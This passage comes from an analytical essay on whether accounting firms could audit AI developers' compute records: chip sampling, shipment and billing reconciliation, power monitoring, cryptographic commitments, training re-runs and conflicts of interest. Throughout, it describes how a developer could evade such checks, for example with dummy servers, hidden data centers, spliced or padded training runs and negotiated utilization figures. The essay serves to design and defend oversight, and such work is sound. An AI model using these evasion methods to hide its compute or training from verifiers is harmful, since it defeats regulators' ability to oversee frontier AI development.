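| 1% | 1,000 | 299 | 3.1 × 10^24 operations |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 2,950 | 3.1 × 10^23 operations |

The smallest shortfall the firm should look for depends on who will read its report. A regulator worried about secret training runs could accept an undetected shortfall of 1 percent, because 1,000 missing chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Illinois law. An official who enforces export controls probably could not, because smuggling 1,000 chips is serious whatever they compute.

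When the firm finds a chip missing, it knows that something is wrong but not how many chips are missing in total. If 3 of the 299 chips are missing, the best guess is 1,000 for the whole list, but the true number could plausibly be between 200 and 2,900.

The arithmetic also holds only if the developer can't influence the sample. The developer must hand over a final list before the firm picks which chips to check, and the firm needs staff at all five data centers on the same morning, because the developer could otherwise truck chips from one to the next. The Super Micro indictment describes staged dummy servers, so a serial-number sticker shouldn't count as proof either. A cryptographic key inside the chip is harder to fake, though Baker and colleagues cite several cases in which individual researchers with small budgets broke the security features of leading technology companies. Having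 each sampled chip run a short calculation would at least rule out an empty box.

### Finding the chips left off it

Now suppose the developer has another 30,000 chips in a sixth data center and never lists them. Those chips could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. The 299 checks would give the same results as before, because each starts from the developer's own list. To find the unlisted chips, the firm needs evidence that the developer did not write.

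The best place to start is the chipmaker's shipment data. If the chipmaker reports that 130,000 chips went to the developer and its suppliers, the firm can check the serial numbers against the registry by computer and find 30,000 with no entry. The chipmaker has to send the data straight to the firm, because a copy that passed through the developer would be no more reliable than the letters EY accepted at Wirecard.

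Shipment data also has gaps. Server makers, distributors and cloud companies handle many chips before anyone uses them, so each would have to report its transfers too. Chips shipped before any registry existed are a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about 500,000 H100 chips in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. They think it may be possible to trace the owners of many existing chips, but not all. They also warn that in a dispute between countries, a chipmaker might help a developer from its own country cheat.

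For rented chips, the cloud company's billing records can serve the same purpose. Anthropic, which filed to go public in October 2026, has large contracts of this kind. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), it agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. The SpaceXAI payments come to about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity has been delivered. A firm checking Anthropic's compute records could ask both suppliers how many chip-hours they delivered. But SpaceXAI also trains its own models, so some of the evidence would come from a rival.

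Contracts alone would be a less reliable guide to computing power than billing records. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of contractual obligations in November, plus an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under arrangements with no fixed dollar commitment. An accounting firm that added up only the fixed commitments would miss any computing power supplied under the other arrangements.

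Accountants' expertise in financial audits could also help expose hidden chips. The 30,000 hidden chips would cost $900 million at $30,000 each, a price that Baker and colleagues use for an H100. The developer would have to disguise that payment in its accounts as well as omit the chips from its registry. Baker and colleagues class financial audits as only a supplement to stronger checks, because a company can forge documents, but they say forgery is harder when employees have a safe way to report it.

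Electricity use is another clue. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the 100,000 declared chips would need 140 megawatts. If the electricity company reports that the five sites drew 180 megawatts, the extra 40 would be enough for more than 28,000 chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate modelling, and that no published study reports how often such a test would raise a false alarm. Someone would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and the bills for the five sites wouldn't cover any undeclared site.

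A site inspection has the same limit. Inspectors can find an extra row of servers or a locked room only at a data center they know about. Nuclear inspectors also check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no concealed rooms, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing this for data centers. A government could use infrared cameras to look for heat from an undeclared building, but the developer could put the chips underground or divide them among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. They expect developers will be able to spread one large training run over many sites, some with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

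A sixth data center also needs electricians, engineers and purchasing staff, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which a developer regularly sends relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls, so that nobody can tell from a visit who has reported something. An accounting firm could run that office, but employees might reasonably hesitate to confide in a firm that their employer had hired.

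### Adding up the training runs

A secret run on declared chips would pass every test so far, because the chips are real and on the list. The firm has to compare what the chips could have done with what the developer says they did. Over 90 days:

100,000 chips × 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

If the developer has declared two runs of 10^26 operations each, 1.1 × 10^26 operations remain unexplained, more than a whole run at the Illinois threshold. That means 77 million of the 216 million chip-hours used have no declared purpose.

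The gap doesn't prove that the developer cheated. It may have used the chips to answer customers' questions or run small experiments, or the chips may have been waiting for repairs. But a developer should be able to account for that many hours with documents, and the firm should treat them as missing until the developer does.

The developer could also dispute the 40 percent.

| Utilization | Total computation in 90 days | Left after the declared runs | Enough for a run at the Illinois threshold? |
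|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 38% | 2.95 × 10^26 | 0.95 × 10^26 | No |
| 26% | 2.02 × 10^26 | 0.02 × 10^26 | No |

A disagreement over two percentage points therefore decides whether the regulator has a case. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, and there is no simple way to measure it from outside the chip. They describe three ways around this:

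- The checker can assume that the declared runs were efficient. If 50 percent is the best that anyone could achieve on such runs, the two of them needed only 111 million chip-hours, and the developer must explain the other 105 million. It gains nothing by claiming to be inefficient, but an honest developer with slow software could fail the test.
- The checker can measure the chips' power and estimate how many operations they performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training because that is quicker than fetching a stored result, so the checker also has to limit how much repetition a developer may claim.
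- The checker can compare the pattern of power use and data traffic over time with the pattern that the declared runs should have produced.

Software can also help separate training from other work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. But those results come from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against a developer that disguises its training.

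A cleverer developer could leave no gap by inflating its declared runs until they filled the missing 1.1 × 10^26, for example by reporting the same work twice or padding the code with calculations the chips never did. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects totals alone to be too weak a check on secret AI development and wants evidence of every separate job the chips perform.

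### Testing a declared run without holding it

The firm can collect such evidence without taking the developer's secrets. At regular intervals during training, the developer saves the model state to a file and runs it through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one character of the file gives a different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. The developer signs the string and sends it to the firm the same day. Months later, the firm asks for a saved state chosen at random, the developer produces the file, and the firm checks that it gives the same string. The string is called a cryptographic commitment because the developer cannot later swap the file for another without the firm noticing.

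In Cankaya's design, the checker holds only these strings, and the files never leave the data center. Devices attached to the network cables record what the chips send and receive, so the evidence doesn't depend on the developer's logs. A hacker who stole the strings from an accounting firm would gain almost nothing of commercial value. The firm probably also wouldn't violate the ban on hosting an audit client's records, since the developer's own files would remain complete.

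If only the developer has the files, it can delete an incriminating one and leave the firm with a string that matches no file. A law or contract would have to treat a missing file as a failed check. It could also require a second copy in a locked room at the data center that neither the developer nor the firm can enter alone. The strings also don't show that a file was accurate when the developer made it, since the developer could commit to an invented log as easily as to a real one.

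To test whether a training run happened, the checker repeats part of it. It loads a saved state, runs the next stretch of training with the recorded code and data, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved state. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations has 10,000 saved states. Each stretch takes 10^22 operations, which 1,000 chips could repeat in about seven hours. If the developer had faked 10 percent of the stretches, 29 re-runs, taking about eight days in total, would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. With only forty saved states, as in the earlier hosting example, a single re-run would occupy the same 1,000 chips for more than two months. Rules for compute records would therefore need to set how often developers must save their work.

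Baker and colleagues list several ways to beat this test. A developer could splice together pieces of different runs, so that only the joins were false, and a random sample would seldom include a join. Checking every stretch with a test that needs little computing, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's numbers, could catch this. The developer could also submit code that appears to train the model but copies in finished results hidden among the data. Researchers have proposed defences against such tricks, but have tested them in only a few experiments. Even when the records are honest, a re-run won't match them perfectly, because of small random differences in how chips calculate, so the checker has to decide how much difference to accept.

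A re-run can test only runs that the developer has declared. It still helps to expose hidden runs, because it shows how much computation the declared runs really took. The developer then can't overstate those amounts to account for the computation a hidden run used.

Few of these tools are ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates cloud billing records as usable today and power monitoring as usable for rough checks. Tamper-resistant meters inside the chips would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. The H100 already counts its own operations, but its designers meant the counters for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* found that experts disagreed widely on whether verification hardware could work between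 rival states. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

As of April 2026, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. An accounting firm that started work now would use invoices, billing records, electricity bills and site visits.

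### What accountants can do themselves

| Task | Could accountants do it? | Who else they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Match serial numbers with shipment data | Yes | Nobody |
| Look for unexplained payments | Yes | Nobody |
| Find sampled chips | Mostly | A hardware engineer to recognise a dummy |
| Store commitments and control access to them | Mostly | A cryptographer to review the system |
| Judge a utilization figure | No | Engineers who have tuned large training runs |
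| Re-run stretches of training | No | Machine-learning engineers and a secure set of chips |
| Detect tampering with meters or chips | No | Hardware security specialists |

Hiring the specialists would be difficult. An academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

In the Journal of Accountancy article *A new frontier*, Richard Jackson of EY recommends pairing an auditor with a technology specialist. The article adds that licensing rules already require accountants to have the relevant expertise on their team. But an accountant would still have little basis for rejecting an engineer's view that 38 percent is a reasonable figure.

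The firm would also need agreed criteria to test against. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit software company Caseware told the magazine that a vendor first considers its own risks and what it is trying to prevent, which later helps to determine the criteria, a process she calls "scope negotiation". This is sensible for a company that wants assurance about its recruitment software, but a developer could negotiate a utilization figure for its own compute audit that eliminated the gap before the firm began work.

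### Who else the firm works for

A Big Four firm might already have ties to the developer or to the companies whose records it would use to check the developer.

| Existing tie | Problem | Where an outsider could find it |
|---|---|---|
| It audits the developer's accounts | It could lose two contracts by reporting a gap, and keeping the records might count as hosting | The developer's prospectus or annual report |
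| It audits a cloud company that rents chips to the developer | It might have to report that one client's records contradict another's | The cloud company's annual report |
| It audits the chipmaker | It has seen sales records that it may not use for another client without consent | The chipmaker's annual report |
| It sells or resells the developer's models | A scandal at the developer would hurt its own sales | Announcements by either company |
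| It uses the developer's models in its own work | It depends on the developer for a tool that its staff need | The firm's own publications |

All four firms could have ties to companies involved in the check. One might audit the developer, another its largest cloud supplier and a third the chipmaker, while the fourth might resell the developer's models to its consulting clients. A regulator would then have to decide which tie matters least.

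The chipmaker's auditor would probably be the best of the four. It earns nothing from the developer, and the chipmaker has no obvious reason to hide sales it has already reported to investors. The chipmaker might not want to help expose a large customer, however. The reseller would be a worse choice, even though the Illinois law might not ban its resale agreement.

The prospect of future business is harder to regulate than existing business ties. According to the *Journal of Accountancy* article, EY is extending its security reports and other assurance services to cover AI systems from development to retirement. A firm that hopes to sell such work to a developer has a reason to accommodate that developer now, and no annual report will disclose that incentive.

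### For and against an accounting firm

The best argument for accounting firms is that they could start soon. Their staff hold licences they can lose for misconduct, work under written standards and routinely handle clients' secrets. The largest networks could send people to data centers in several countries on the same day, which few other private organisations could do.

Accounting firms already examine cloud companies. Their SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports can cover whether a company's systems are secure and process data correctly. If such a report covered the system that counts chip-hours for billing, a checker would have more reason to rely on the bills.

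A public agency would take longer to build. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared auditing in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear security and company accounts. It estimates that the body responsible for AI audits in the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of employees. It found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are severe, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify.

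Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests that require access to a model's inner workings, while private auditors under public oversight examine governance and security. Under this division, an accounting firm could count chips and test how well the records are protected, and a government institute would re-run the training. Their study is a reasonable guide, but it describes how industries divide this work and does not measure whether the arrangement prevents failures.

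There are other objections to using an accounting firm besides the fact that the developer pays it. The firm would need outside engineers for the hardest judgments, so its own staff would match lists, visit sites, look for odd payments and store short strings of characters. A public registry could do the matching and storage at little cost. Accountants are worth hiring for the visits and the search for hidden payments, but a regulator could hire them for that work alone without making the firm keeper of the records.

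An accounting firm also offers little protection against a government that wants to cheat. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which a government and all the companies in its country work together to deceive the other side. Those companies would include the local office of an international accounting network, and the Big Four's Chinese affiliates have already followed China's orders over those of the United States when the two governments disagreed.

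*Frontier AI Auditing* divides audits of AI developers into four levels of assurance. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and according to the paper, the top two levels are not yet feasible. An accounting firm might therefore satisfy a state regulator that wants to catch careless or mildly dishonest companies, but it could not give the United States or China enough confidence to limit its own AI development.

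### Three arrangements

Any competent firm could do the 299 chip checks, so the choice of arrangement matters mainly when someone finds the 77 million unexplained chip-hours.

If the developer pays one firm to do all three jobs, the partner in charge takes the question to the developer. Its engineers reply that the chips ran at 38 percent, which is plausible and hard for the partner to test. Accepting that answer brings the gap below the Illinois threshold and helps the firm keep the client. The firm then files its own working notes and reports that it found no undeclared run above the threshold. This arrangement is the cheapest and fastest to set up and gives the fewest people access to sensitive material, and developers might accept it without a law. It would work well enough for an honest developer, since the firm would find clerical errors and keep a record that nobody could quietly rewrite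 later. But if the firm gave in to the developer, outsiders probably wouldn't learn that the question had come up.

A levy could pay for a separate keeper, either a non-profit or a public body. Developers would send it their commitments, while chipmakers and cloud companies would send it shipment and billing data directly. The keeper would compare the figures every month and report any large gap to the regulator and an accounting firm at the same time. The accounting firm would visit the sites and investigate, but it would not control the records or decide who heard about the problem. The developer could still argue for 38 percent utilization, but the keeper could tell whether that was unusual by comparing it with what other developers had reported for similar chips.

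If the keeper cost $24 million a year and twelve developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million a year. That is less than Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI for half an hour of computing once all the capacity is running.

The keeper's weakness is that it would hold information about every developer in one place. Commitments would limit the damage from a leak of training records, but the shipment and billing data would still show how much computing power each rival had. The accounting firm would have its own conflict of interest if the keeper hired it to report on the keeper's security, so the regulator should appoint the firm for that task.

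Alternatively, a regulator could assign an accounting firm to the developer by lot, set its fee and replace it every three years, while a public inspector repeated a fifth of its checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The partner would know that an inspector with their own engineers might recheck the 38 percent figure, and the firm would not lose the client over a harsh finding. This deals with the firm's motives more directly than the levy-funded keeper does, but the firm would still be checking records it kept itself. The inspector would also compete for the same few engineers, and the regulator might have almost no firms left to assign after excluding those with ties to the developer.

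| | Developer-paid firm | Levy-funded keeper with an accounting firm | Assigned firm with a public inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Developer | Keeper, or the regulator for checks on the keeper | Regulator, by lot |
| Who holds the commitments | The firm | The keeper | The firm, with a copy for the regulator |
| Who first hears of a gap | Developer | Regulator and accounting firm together | Regulator and developer together |
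| Who tests the 38 percent claim | Probably nobody | The keeper, by comparing developers | The inspector, in a sample of cases |
| New law needed | None, if the developer agrees | A levy and a duty on suppliers to report | Powers to assign firms, set fees and inspect |
| Main weakness | The client can talk the firm round | One body holds data on every rival | Too few firms and engineers |

A government could also combine the levy-funded keeper with an assigned accounting firm and repeat checks. The keeper would then not need to trust the firm's files, and the firm would not depend on the developer for its next contract. This arrangement would be the most expensive and the slowest to set up.

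The sixth data center remains the hardest case. Under any of the arrangements, the checker would probably find its 30,000 chips only if the chipmaker and the companies that resold them were willing or obliged to disclose their sales. A contract between the developer and an accounting firm can't oblige them to do so, and the Illinois law doesn't.
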